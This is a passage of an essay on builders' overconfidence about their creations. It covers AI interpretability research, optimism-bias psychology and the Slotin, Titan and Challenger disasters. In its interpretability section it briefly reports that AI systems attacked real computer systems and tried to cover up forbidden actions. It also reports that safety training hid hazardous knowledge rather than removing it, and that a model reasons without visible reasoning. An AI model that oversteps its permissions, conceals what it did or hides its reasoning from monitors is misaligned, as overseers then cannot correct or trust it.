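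### What AI developers choose and what training sets

Vico's principle applies least well to AI, because developers do not write the part of a modern AI system that determines its behaviour. They mainly choose the structure of a neural network, the data it is trained on, and an objective, such as predicting the next word of a text. A neural network is a large arrangement of simple units called neurons, each of which takes in numbers, does a little arithmetic and passes a number on. A training program adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, so that the network does better on the objective.

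A network with a single weight shows how this works. Suppose it multiplies its input by a weight *w*, and the training data has one example, in which an input of 2 should give 6. The developer starts *w* at 1, so the network answers 2. The objective is to minimize the squared error, (2*w* − 6)². Its slope at *w* = 1 is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so the error shrinks as *w* rises. The program moves *w* against the slope by a tenth of the slope's size, to 2.6, and the network answers 5.2. The next step takes *w* to 2.92, and further steps bring it closer to 3.

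The developer wrote only the rule for changing *w*, and applying that rule to the data produced the 3. With one weight this hardly matters, since anybody can see that the network triples its input. But a mid-sized language model has about 32 billion weights, and people want it to answer questions about tax law, for which nobody could write down the correct weights in advance.

Samuel chose the features that his checkers program weighed, so he could at least read the result and see, for example, that one program gave more weight to mobility than another. A neural network learns its features as well as their weights. Its developers can print out every number in it and record everything it computes as it answers, which no biologist can do with a brain, but they still have to discover what the numbers mean. In late 2025 the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the AI company Anthropic publishes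 research on the insides of its models, said of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

Builders who publicly say they don't understand their models are not under an illusion of explanatory depth, or at least not a simple one. Their colleagues who train and use the models every day are at greater risk of this illusion. They become very good at getting a model to do what they want, and may mistake this skill for knowing why the model does it.

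### What developers can now read inside a model

Interpretability researchers have made quick progress on the problem in 2026. They had been held up by the discovery that many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second model to separate the first model's concepts, and studied the second model instead.

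In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this detour may be unnecessary, because a model's own neurons broke its computation into as few active pieces as the learned substitutes did. In October, Cammarata went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped discover the original evidence for folding but now thinks the field misread it. Counting each neuron's positive and negative signals separately, Cammarata estimated that about 90 percent of these signals in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7 percent have two related jobs. Researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 percent of the neurons in an older model, even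 by its most generous measure.

These percentages depend on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and someone counting strictly could call that three jobs. Cammarata offers the figures as a rough guide and the essay as a working hypothesis.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study from Goodfire, tested whether descriptions of neurons are useful for prediction. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a short description of what it does. A second model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire on a given passage, and was right 95 percent of the time. This test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text, and a passage about Colorado is easier to tell from random text than from a passage about Wyoming.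 In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its signal with one simulated from the description, which repaired 73 percent of the damage they thought repairable.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached similar conclusions by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of sampled cases or fewer. One neuron added the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of a Gospel, although it had seemed to respond to unrelated things.

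Developers can now read many of the parts of an AI system, so the claim that these systems are black boxes is too strong. But reading the parts is still far from enough to predict the whole, as it was for Conway. Shone and Dunlap found that a single fact is usually spread over many neurons, so a researcher has to change a lot of them before the model gets the fact wrong. Most of these results also come from models that anyone can download. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire on LessWrong, points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on those companies' unpublished designs.

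Some developers use training to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and then check that the model fails questions on the subject. In a second Anthropic study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked inside models trained this way. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so a developer who relied on the questions would have wrongly concluded that it was gone. Examining the neurons helped to expose the mistake, although neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained for the job.

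The largest interpretability teams have lowered their aims. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards problems it could solve directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team there used to aim for a full understanding of the mechanisms, but now does more work that could help with safety within about 18 months, partly because AI systems have already attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do. Some of this work involves finding out what a model was "thinking" after it has misbehaved, which raises Wiener's problem that understanding may come too late.

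Anthropic's team also wants to catch such behaviour while it is happening. In May, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced one of the team's newer tools, which puts a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. Developers have been able to follow a model's thinking more easily by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

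## Optimism about one's own risk and the feeling of control

A builder who knows that a machine can kill may still expect it to kill somebody else. Psychologists call this error optimism bias, the tendency to judge bad outcomes less likely for oneself than the evidence supports. Its effect on behaviour would be much like that of assuming the machine cannot kill its builder, because a person who feels exempt from a danger has as little reason to take precautions as one who sees no danger.

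### Comparing oneself with the average student

The psychologist Neil Weinstein gave the standard demonstration in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980). He asked 258 college students about 42 events, some welcome, such as owning a home, and some unwelcome, such as having a heart attack before the age of 40. Nobody knew any student's real chance of a heart attack, so he could not check their estimates directly and asked how their chances compared with their classmates'. One student who answers "below average" may be right, perhaps because her family is long-lived, but a whole class cannot be below its own average. If the answers lean that way, some students seem to be wrong. Researchers call this leaning comparative optimism.

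On average, the students put their chances of the good events about 15 percent above their classmates' and their chances of the bad events about 20 percent below. They felt safest from a drinking problem, rating their chances 58 percent below average, but thought they were slightly more likely than others to be burgled. In general, they were more optimistic about misfortunes that people think they can prevent.

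One possible explanation is that people deny a danger because it frightens them. Weinstein noted in *Unrealistic Optimism About Health Problems* that this explanation predicts the most optimism about the most threatening events. His 1980 results showed no such relationship, so they do not support the idea that people dismiss a catastrophe because it is too terrible to think about.

His second experiment suggested that some of this optimism comes from overlooking other people's advantages. He had students list the things that affected their own chances of eight events, then showed the lists to other students. Those who read the lists became less optimistic, though some optimism remained. A student who exercises every day may count it in her favour and forget that many of her classmates exercise too. Later experiments also suggest that people think mostly about themselves when they make these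 comparisons. People tend to rate themselves likelier than average to experience common events and less likely to experience rare ones, whether the events are good or bad. This makes them too pessimistic about common misfortunes, but we would expect them to be optimistic about a fatal accident with their own invention, because such accidents are rare.

### The illusion of control

In 1975 Ellen Langer reported experiments on what she named the illusion of control, the belief that one has more influence over an outcome than one really does. In the best-known experiment, office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets. Half chose their own ticket and half were given one. When Langer later asked what price they would sell it for, those who had chosen asked for $8.67 on average and the others asked for $1.96, although every ticket was equally likely to win. In another experiment, men bet on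 who would draw the higher card. They bet about 16 cents a round against a nervous, badly dressed opponent and 11 cents against a confident one, although an opponent's competence could not affect the draw.

Langer's office workers said how much they would sell their lottery tickets for, but not how likely they thought they were to win. Those who had picked their own tickets may have asked for more because they would have regretted selling them, just as people in the IKEA experiments put a higher price on boxes they had built. In 17 experiments with almost 11,000 participants, Joowon Klusowski, Deborah Small and Joseph Simmons found in 2021 that choosing among equivalent options rarely made people feel more likely to win. Choice seems to affect how people value a gamble more than how they judge its odds, so the lottery study is weaker evidence for an illusion of control than its fame suggests.

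Frank McKenna asked in 1993 whether Weinstein's students were optimistic in general or only believed that they could prevent bad things from happening. To separate the two, he asked people to compare their chance of a car accident with other people's, both as a driver and as a passenger. People who are optimistic in general should think themselves safer than average in both cases. His respondents thought themselves less likely than average to have an accident when they were driving, but not when somebody else was. A second study, which varied how far the driver could prevent the accident, had a similar result. When Cynthia Klein and Marie Helweg-Larsen later pooled the research on the question, they too found that people who feel more in control are more optimistic about their own risk. The link was stronger among students and among Americans, who are also the people psychologists test most.

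If this applies to machines other than cars, builders should feel safer than the people they carry or employ, because they are the ones in control. That feeling is sometimes justified, since a driver does have some control and a careful one has fewer accidents. Ola Svenson's 1981 survey gives better evidence that many drivers are mistaken. He asked people to compare themselves with the median driver in their group, and 88 percent of his American students and 77 percent of his Swedish ones thought they were safer, although at most half of a group can be. Even this result may arise because people define safety differently. If one driver judges safety by never speeding and another by quick reactions, each can be right by their own standard.

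### How a group can look optimistic when nobody is wrong

Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn raised a more basic objection to Weinstein's method in 2011. Suppose a disease strikes 5 people in every 100, and all of them somehow know their own fate. The 95 who will stay healthy correctly answer that their risk is below average, and the 5 who will fall ill correctly answer that theirs is above it. On a scale from −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely), the group's average answer is

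(95 × −3 + 5 × 3) / 100 = −2.7.

The group looks extremely optimistic, though every answer is right, because the scale can't record how much worse off the five are. In percentage points, the healthy people are each 5 below the average risk and the others are each 95 above it, so the differences cancel out: (95 × −5 + 5 × 95) / 100 = 0. Even Weinstein's own scale, which went up to five times the average, is too short, because the five people's true risk is twenty times the average.

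Small samples make this worse. The chance that a group of 20 people includes nobody who will get the disease is 36 percent (0.95<sup>20</sup>), and all 20 would then be correct to say "below average". Asking people to estimate their own risk and the average person's risk separately causes a different problem. Suppose they all know whether they will get the disease but wrongly believe that it strikes 10 people in 100, when the true figure is 5. Their estimates for themselves will average 5 percent and their estimates for others 10 percent, so they will seem too optimistic about themselves even though their only error was to overestimate other people's risk.

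Real people know only a little about their fate, such as whether their parents had the disease, and this produces a milder version of the same pattern. James Shepperd, Weinstein and colleagues replied in 2013 that statistics cannot be the whole explanation. For example, people are less optimistic when they are in a bad mood, which does not change how rare a disease is. The statistical objection still weakens McKenna's result. People know how they drive and usually know much less about whoever will drive them next year, so even unbiased people could rate their risk as below average when driving and average when riding as a passenger. The objection does not explain Svenson's result, because 88 percent of a group cannot be safer than its median member, however rare accidents are.

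If a test flight has a 5 percent chance of killing the pilot, about 95 of every 100 inventors who fly their own machines and say "it won't kill me" will be right. Neither their survival nor their confidence shows whether they judged the risk well.

### Learning from good and bad news

In 2011 Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Ray Dolan tested why optimism bias might persist despite experience that should correct it. Nineteen people estimated their chances of suffering each of 80 misfortunes, such as cancer or a burglary. After each estimate they saw how often the event happens to people like them, and later they estimated their own chances again. They changed their estimates more when the event was rarer than they had first estimated for themselves than when it was more common. Someone who learned this way while building a technology would adjust their view of its risk more after a reassuring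 test than after a worrying one.

Punit Shah, Harris, Hahn and colleagues challenged the method in 2016. *Study casts doubt on claim that people are over-optimistic*, a summary from Birkbeck, the London university where some of the work took place, describes how they simulated people who responded to the news perfectly rationally. The simulated people had no bias but produced the same pattern of results as real participants. When the researchers used welcome events, such as living past 90, real participants learned less from the good news, which would make them pessimists. The team then ran five experiments that corrected the method as far as possible, and found no sign that people learned more from good news than from bad.

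The method can go wrong when a person's risk differs from the average. Suppose a woman believes that 20 percent of people get a disease. Nobody in her family has had it, so she puts her own chance at half the average, or 10 percent. She then learns that the true average is 14 percent and sensibly lowers her own estimate to 7 percent. But the true average is higher than her original estimate of 10 percent, so the experimenter classes it as bad news and records that she failed to learn from it. The opposite mistake can occur with someone whose risk is twice the average. But most people's risk of a rare disease is below the average, so the two kinds of mistake don't cancel out.

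Neil Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 that the bias remained after they had corrected for such problems. In 2022 Jason Burton and colleagues, including Harris, Shah and Hahn, found the same lopsided learning with neutral events. People have no reason to be optimistic about such events, so this is strong evidence against interpreting the pattern as optimism. The dispute was still open in 2026, and is now mostly about whether this kind of experiment can measure a bias. Until psychologists settle it, the claim that people are optimistic by nature is a poor premise for an argument about technology.

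The critics deny only that people are optimistic in general. According to Birkbeck, Shah accepted that there is ample evidence of optimism in particular people in particular situations, and gave England football fans as an example. A builder who has spent ten years on a machine may be similarly optimistic about it.

### Eighty systems engineers

Most of these experiments tested students, but *The Human Element of Decision Making in Systems Engineers* (Valerdi and Blackburn, 2009) tested systems engineers, who are closer to the builders. They plan large projects and make sure the parts work together. At a conference in Utrecht in 2008, eighty of them answered ten general-knowledge questions, including the population of China and the number of days the Moon takes to orbit the Earth. They gave each answer as a range they were 90 percent sure contained the true figure, so a well-calibrated engineer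 would have got about nine of the ten right.

Only one of the eighty engineers reached 90 percent. The most common score was 30 percent, the average was about 32 percent, and six engineers got nothing right. They did better on ten true-or-false questions, but were still overconfident. When they said they were 100 percent sure, they were right 73 percent of the time, and when they said 90 percent, they were right 69 percent of the time. Their confidence matched their results only when they said they were guessing, at 50 percent.

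Overconfidence is a better word for this than optimism, the term Valerdi and Blackburn use, because the engineers had no stake in the answer when they gave a range for the population of China. The seven specialists at the embankment near Boston made the same mistake. The survey suggests that engineering training does not eliminate overconfidence. It does not show that engineers do worse than other people, who also do badly at such quizzes, because Valerdi and Blackburn did not test a comparison group. It also does not show that engineers make the same mistakes about their own designs.

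Practice may improve calibration. Five graduate students at MIT took similar quizzes three times, discussing their scores in between. The number who got at least 80 percent of their ranges right rose from two in the first round to four in the last. Five students are too few to prove anything, but the result is consistent with the excellent calibration of American weather forecasters, who find out every day whether they were right. People who build a new kind of machine get no such practice with fatal accidents. Valerdi and Blackburn also cite a 1997 study which found that people who carry out a task are more optimistic about it than people who watch, and they advise decision makers to step back and judge as observers.

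### Louis Slotin and the screwdriver

The physicist Louis Slotin had helped to assemble the core of the first atomic bomb. On 21 May 1946, at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, he was showing colleagues how to bring a ball of plutonium close to a chain reaction. When a plutonium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split more atoms. In a ball of that size, so many neutrons escape that the reaction dies out, but a beryllium shell reflects some of them back in. Slotin was lowering the upper half of such a shell over the plutonium, which brought it closer to a runaway reaction. He had removed the spacers that would have kept the two halves apart if his hand slipped, and was separating them with the blade of a screwdriver instead.

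The screwdriver slipped and the shell closed. The people in the room saw a flash of blue light, and Slotin threw the upper half onto the floor. He died of radiation sickness nine days later. The seven others survived.

Slotin cannot have believed that the core was harmless. Nine months earlier his colleague Harry Daghlian had dropped a brick onto the same ball of plutonium and died within a month, and Slotin had visited him in hospital. Enrico Fermi, the physicist who built the first nuclear reactor, reportedly told Slotin that he would be dead within a year if he kept working this way. Slotin may have knowingly accepted a high risk, as many people had during the recent war. But his choice of tool suggests that he trusted his own hand after doing the same demonstration many times. This resembles the confidence of McKenna's drivers more than a belief that nothing he had made could hurt him.

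Slotin recognized the danger at once and stopped it within about a second, which is about as fast as a person can react, but he had already received a fatal dose. This is the simplest form of Wiener's point about the off switch, that control is useless if the harm happens faster than a person can act. After Slotin's death, Los Alamos stopped doing such experiments by hand and had its staff run them by remote control from a safe distance.

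### Stockton Rush and the Titan

Stockton Rush ran the American company OceanGate, which took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible called Titan. On 18 June 2023 he was piloting it at about 3,350 metres when the hull imploded, killing all five people aboard. Three official reports reconstruct what happened: the US Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), and the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* (June 2026).

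Builders of deep-diving submersibles typically put the crew in a sphere of steel or titanium, because a sphere spreads the pressure evenly. OceanGate used a carbon-fibre cylinder with a titanium dome at each end. The strength of carbon fibre depends heavily on how well the maker lays and cures it, and this cylinder had wavy layers and small gaps. Two one-third-scale models failed at pressures equivalent to depths of 3,000 and 3,300 metres, well short of the Titanic wreck at about 3,800 metres. OceanGate blamed defects that it thought a full-sized hull would not share. It then changed its manufacturing method but never tested a model made the new way. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, normal practice would be to put full-scale hulls through hundreds or possibly thousands of pressure cycles. OceanGate put its hull through four, so it knew that the hull could reach the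 Titanic but not how many times.

Rush had heard many warnings, most of them about an earlier carbon fibre hull. According to the US Coast Guard, OceanGate's director of marine operations wrote an inspection report in January 2018 listing 26 components that needed attention. He argued for more tests of the hull, and Rush fired him within days. That spring, more than 20 people in the submersible industry signed a letter urging Rush to follow the industry's established safety practices. They had hoped a professional society would send it. The society declined, but Rush received a draft and phoned to complain.

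In April 2019 an experienced submersible pilot went down with Rush in the Bahamas and heard sharp noises like gunshots coming from one part of the hull. He wrote to Rush that the material there might be breaking down. Rush replied that he wanted to make up to five more dives, partly to collect more data on the noises. The next month another pilot shone a torch behind the lining and found a crack about four feet (1.2 metres) long. One of the company's directors testified that Rush wanted to grind the crack out and have the vessel diving again in three weeks. OceanGate retired the hull only after tests in a pressure chamber had confirmed the damage. Rush did not ignore all the evidence, since he eventually replaced a hull he knew was bad, but the new hull was also made of carbon fibre.

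Rush also relied on sensors to judge how long a hull would last, and kept telling people that they would warn of a failure. Acoustic sensors detected the sound of breaking fibres and turned a display from green to yellow to red, while strain gauges measured how the hull deformed. After a warning, the crew would have needed at least three and a half hours to reach the surface and get out, and nobody had tested whether a failing hull would last that long. An engineer from the University of Washington testified that the data could help to decide between dives whether the hull was still fit for use, but that the system was not designed to predict an imminent collapse. It had no audible alarm, and a former director of engineering said that Rush had refused to have one.

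Rush therefore only had to believe that he would find out in time if the hull was going to fail, which is a belief about control. The monitoring system may even have worked as the engineer described. On 15 July 2022 people aboard heard a loud bang as Titan was surfacing, and the strain readings looked different on later dives. The NTSB concluded that layers of the hull had probably separated and that OceanGate should have taken Titan out of service at once, but did not know this because it had misread the data. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada is more cautious about the bang, because OceanGate never inspected the hull thoroughly afterwards, and thinks that damage probably built up with every dive. On the last dive the crew reported dropping two weights, and the hull failed about five seconds after the message appeared on the support ship's screen. No sensor data survived from that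 dive.

Stockton Rush's presence aboard Titan is unusually good evidence of what he believed, because he was risking his own life. His statements are much weaker evidence, since a manufacturer may lie about a product's safety. The US Coast Guard found that he had made sustained efforts to present Titan as indestructible, and that OceanGate blamed the cancellation of its 2019 expedition on a support ship without telling its customers about the crack in the hull. It attributed his decision to keep diving after the 2022 noises to overconfidence, financial pressure and the demands of running the expeditions. OceanGate was spending its customers' fees as they came in, so stopping would have been expensive. Nobody can now say how much each of these factors influenced him.

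Confidence in the vessel also varied at OceanGate. The NTSB reports that staff on the final expedition called safety a priority and thought the biggest hazard was ferrying people in small boats. Others said the company ignored problems with the design. The first director of engineering refused to dive in the original hull, which he had designed, saying he did not trust the crew who would operate it. He seems to have trusted his own part of the work but been unwilling to go as a passenger.

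### Counting the inventors who survived

Slotin and Rush both appear on popular lists of people who died by their own inventions, along with Otto Lilienthal, who crashed one of his gliders in 1896. Such lists are weak evidence that inventors are overconfident, because they select people for having died this way. The Wright brothers also flew their own machines but are not listed, because Wilbur died of typhoid and Orville of a heart attack.

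Suppose the list has 20 names, and every inventor on it had put the risk of dying while testing the machine at 1 in 1,000. If 20,000 inventors had run similar tests and made the same estimate, we would expect 20,000 × 0.001 = 20 deaths, so their estimate would have been accurate for the group. If only 2,000 had run them, we would expect 2 deaths, and 20 would mean that they had underestimated the risk about tenfold. The list would be the same in both cases, so to tell them apart we would need to know how many inventors took such risks and how dangerous they thought their machines were. Hardly anybody has recorded either.

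The records are also far more detailed for founders who died than for those who survived. Investigators read Rush's emails, listened to his recorded meetings and questioned his former staff because five people had died. Other founders have surely ignored an alarming letter or pushed out a pessimistic engineer without coming to harm, but no investigators have gone through their correspondence. Without records of those cases, we can't say how often disaster follows warnings like the ones Rush received.

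A rough count suggests that Rush was unusual among submersible builders. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada lists only two other fatal accidents on commercial submersibles, one in 1973 and one in 2025, although it cautions that operators do not always report accidents. It found no other crewed vessel built for deep dives with carbon fibre in its pressure hull. A fair study of how submersible builders judge risk would have to include those who chose titanium, paid for outside inspections and survived their dives.

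## How a record without accidents is taken as proof of safety

In 1907 Captain Edward Smith brought the liner Adriatic into New York on her maiden voyage and told reporters that his nearly forty years at sea had been "uneventful". He said he had never had an accident worth speaking about and could not imagine what would make a ship founder, because "modern shipbuilding has gone beyond that". Five years later he was commanding the Titanic when she struck an iceberg and sank, killing him and about 1,500 others.

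These quotations come from an article of 16 April 1912, the day after the sinking, reproduced in Encyclopedia Titanica's *Veteran Commander of Titanic Went Forty Years Without Accident of Any Kind*. They make Smith sound surer than he was. *Captain Smith's Titanic Quote* traces his remarks on shipbuilding to publications from before the disaster, in which he said only that shipbuilding had reduced the danger "to a minimum". He also said of the Adriatic, "I will not assert that she is unsinkable". He claimed that she would stay afloat long enough for everybody to get off. The Titanic did stay afloat for more than two and a half hours, but she had lifeboats for only about half the people on board.

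Smith's record was also less clean than he remembered. Titanic Officers' *Captain E.J. Smith* reports that the Republic ran aground off New Jersey in 1889 under his command, and that a furnace flue then fractured, killing three men and injuring seven. He may have left this out because the ship survived. In *Life at Sea Is Uneventful*, a newspaper item from his time on the Olympic, he said of his career, "I have been fortunate, I suppose". His employers may have given him more credit, since the 1912 article attributes his promotion to their highest post to his forty quiet years.

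### The rule of three

A long run without accidents is evidence of safety, and statisticians can work out how strong that evidence is. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended a rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths from keyhole surgery. The statistician James Hanley had published the rule in 1983. If nothing has gone wrong in *n* operations, we can be 95 percent confident that the risk per operation is no more than about 3/*n*. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death may therefore still have a long-run death rate of up to 3 percent.

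The rule assumes that every operation has the same chance *p* of killing the patient, whatever happened in the others. The chance of *n* operations without a death is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls as *p* rises. The rule's limit is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5 percent. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> is close to e<sup>−*pn*</sup>, and e<sup>−3</sup> is about 0.05, so *pn* is about 3 at the limit, which is where the 3 in the rule comes from.

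The limit is the highest risk that fits the record reasonably well, and the real risk is probably lower. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such limits gives a more pessimistic result than intended. But a clean record alone doesn't give a good best estimate either, because the estimate also depends on the starting assumption. After 24 successes and no failures, someone who began by thinking every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely should expect about 1 failure in 26 attempts, while another standard starting assumption gives 1 in 50. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using whatever else is known about the risk, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". For a machine, that could include tests of its parts and the record of similar machines.

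### Twenty-four safe flights

The Space Shuttle flew 24 times between April 1981 and January 1986 and brought every crew home. On the 25th flight, on 28 January 1986, Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch and all seven people aboard died.

The 24 safe flights were compatible with a risk of up to about 12 percent per flight. At that risk, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is still about 5 percent (0.883<sup>24</sup> ≈ 0.05). NASA's managers put the risk at 1 in 100,000. To support that figure from the flight record alone, they would have needed about 300,000 safe flights, or one a day for more than 800 years.

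The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, made the managers' figure famous. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report, that the working engineers put the risk at roughly 1 in 100, a thousand times higher than management did. For the main engines alone, engineers at the company that made them estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre 1 in 300, and an independent consultant 1 or 2 in 100.

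The table gives the chance of 24 safe flights in a row at four levels of risk. The Shuttle program eventually flew 135 missions and lost two orbiters, and NASA later recalculated the risk of the early flights.

| Source of the figure | Risk of loss per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights |
|---|---|---|
| NASA management before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |
| Working engineers before Challenger | 1 in 100 | 79% |
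| Final count, two losses in 135 flights | 1 in 67.5 | 70% |
| NASA's later recalculation for flights 10 to 25 | 1 in 10 | 8% |

The shuttle's first 24 flights were likely to pass without an accident whether the managers or the engineers were right about the risk, so their success was weak evidence for the managers' estimate. Someone who thought the two estimates equally probable before the first flight should have given the managers' estimate a probability of only 56 percent after the 24th. The loss of Challenger was much stronger evidence, because it was a thousand times more likely on the engineers' estimate. The same person should then have lowered the probability that the managers were right to about 1 in 800.

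NASA could have judged the Shuttle's risk before any accident from the record of other rockets. The officer responsible for range safety had counted nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a more reasonable failure rate for mature designs, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. Each Shuttle used two such rockets as boosters, which doubles the risk. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Yet they also cited the high success rate of past crewed flights as evidence. Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, describes an earlier study that found a booster failure rate of about 1 in 40, but NASA chose to assume 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000.

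Feynman could not tell whether the managers believed their figure. They may have exaggerated to keep government funding, or they may have been sincere and badly out of touch with their engineers. Only the second explanation involves anything like the assumption that what they had made could not kill.

The engineers were probably too optimistic as well. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used thirty years of experience to recalculate the risk of the early flights, and found that it hardly fell over the first 25. Later it fell in steps, mainly after the two accidents had exposed their causes. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) relays Florida Today's report that the recalculated chance of disaster was 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, and 1 in 90 by the end of the program. If these figures are right, the first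 24 crews were lucky to have all survived. Their survival is also mild evidence that the figures are too high.

Nobody needed to know the Shuttle's exact risk to see that 1 in 100,000 was wrong. But the comment by the programme's manager, John Shannon, to Florida Today that "there was no way to know at the time" is partly fair. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) estimates that the true risk just before Challenger was about five times what a detailed analysis of the Shuttle's parts would have given at the time.

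### Near misses that people count as successes

Feynman argued that if the risk of a flight was high, the Shuttle should have had problems and near failures before it was lost, and it had. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University have studied why people learn so little from such warnings. They define a near miss as an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster but by luck did not.

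*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) found that people tend to judge a near miss as a success. In a second experiment, two groups received the same data on how often a failure occurs, and one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option. Dillon and Tinsley attribute these choices to a drop in the risk people feel, as distinct from the risk they calculate. Tinsley, quoted in Ribbonfarm's *Should You Count Near-Misses as Successes or Failures?* (2012), suggested that people protect their egos by crediting past outcomes to what they controlled rather than to chance. This would be a version of the illusion of control, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

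Feeling safer after a near miss can be reasonable. If a lorry hits a bridge and the bridge stands, the bridge's owner has learned that it can withstand such a blow. He would be wrong to feel safer if the lorry had stopped a metre short, because the bridge's strength would have had nothing to do with the outcome. In both cases he has learned that lorries come off the road there, which is a reason for concern.

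How people respond to a near miss seems to depend on how they see it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not happen take more risks afterwards, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened take more precautions. A company could therefore learn more from its near misses by having someone describe how each might have ended, which costs little. However, these experiments asked people to make decisions on paper, whereas an engineer who stops a real launch has to defend the delay.

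### The O-rings and the normalization of deviance

Each Shuttle booster was built in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints against hot gas. The designers did not expect the gas to erode the rings or blow past them, but it did so on the second flight, in 1981. Johnson (2012), in *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report*, lists gas-sealing problems on 14 of the 24 flights before Challenger, including each of the last ten. Somebody counting only lost vehicles would have seen 24 successes, even though the seals had worked as designed on just ten flights.

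Before the Challenger accident, NASA officials knew that hot gas was eroding the O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and they found reasons to accept it. On one flight the gas had eaten a third of the way through a ring's radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when it was cut a full radius deep, so officials said they had a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, replied that this misused the term. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, he argued, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all. Officials also had a formula for predicting erosion, but they had fitted it to scattered data, and some measurements were twice the predicted value.

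He compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving one shot is little comfort for the next. If every sealing problem had carried a one in six chance of destroying the Shuttle, the chance of surviving 14 of them would have been (5/6)<sup>14</sup>, or about 8 percent. The flight record therefore could not rule out a risk that high at the usual 95 percent level. The rule of three also assumes that the next trial is like the previous ones, but engineers had warned just before the launch that it was much colder than on any earlier flight, and cold impaired the seals.

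The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this gradual acceptance of a known fault the normalization of deviance. According to Jones, she found that managers had mostly followed the rules, although she had expected to find that they had broken them under pressure to launch, as the presidential commission had suggested. She concluded that this conformity caused the disaster. Each time the seals eroded, NASA assessed the problem through its standard procedure, classed it as an acceptable risk and flew again. The next assessment then started from the erosion that the last one had accepted. Pressure to keep to the schedule made this easier, and NASA's structure hid the seriousness of the problem from people who might have objected.

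Feynman found the same loosening of standards in an unrelated part, the turbine blades in one of the main engines' fuel pumps. NASA had originally certified an engine for a given running time only if two samples had run twice as long without failing. After a blade cracked at 1,375 seconds (adjusted to full power), NASA made that time the limit for these blades. Later tests found cracks at 1,150 seconds. Some officials argued that a cracked blade had not failed until it broke, and by that definition no engine had yet failed.

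But Feynman found no such decline in standards in the Shuttle's flight software. A separate team tested each new version as a suspicious customer would, and treated any error as very serious, even though it had put nobody in danger. Managers had suggested cutting these tests, partly because the software had a good record. The contrast suggests that normalization depends on who does the checking and what counts as a failure, and was not simply an attitude that everyone at NASA shared.

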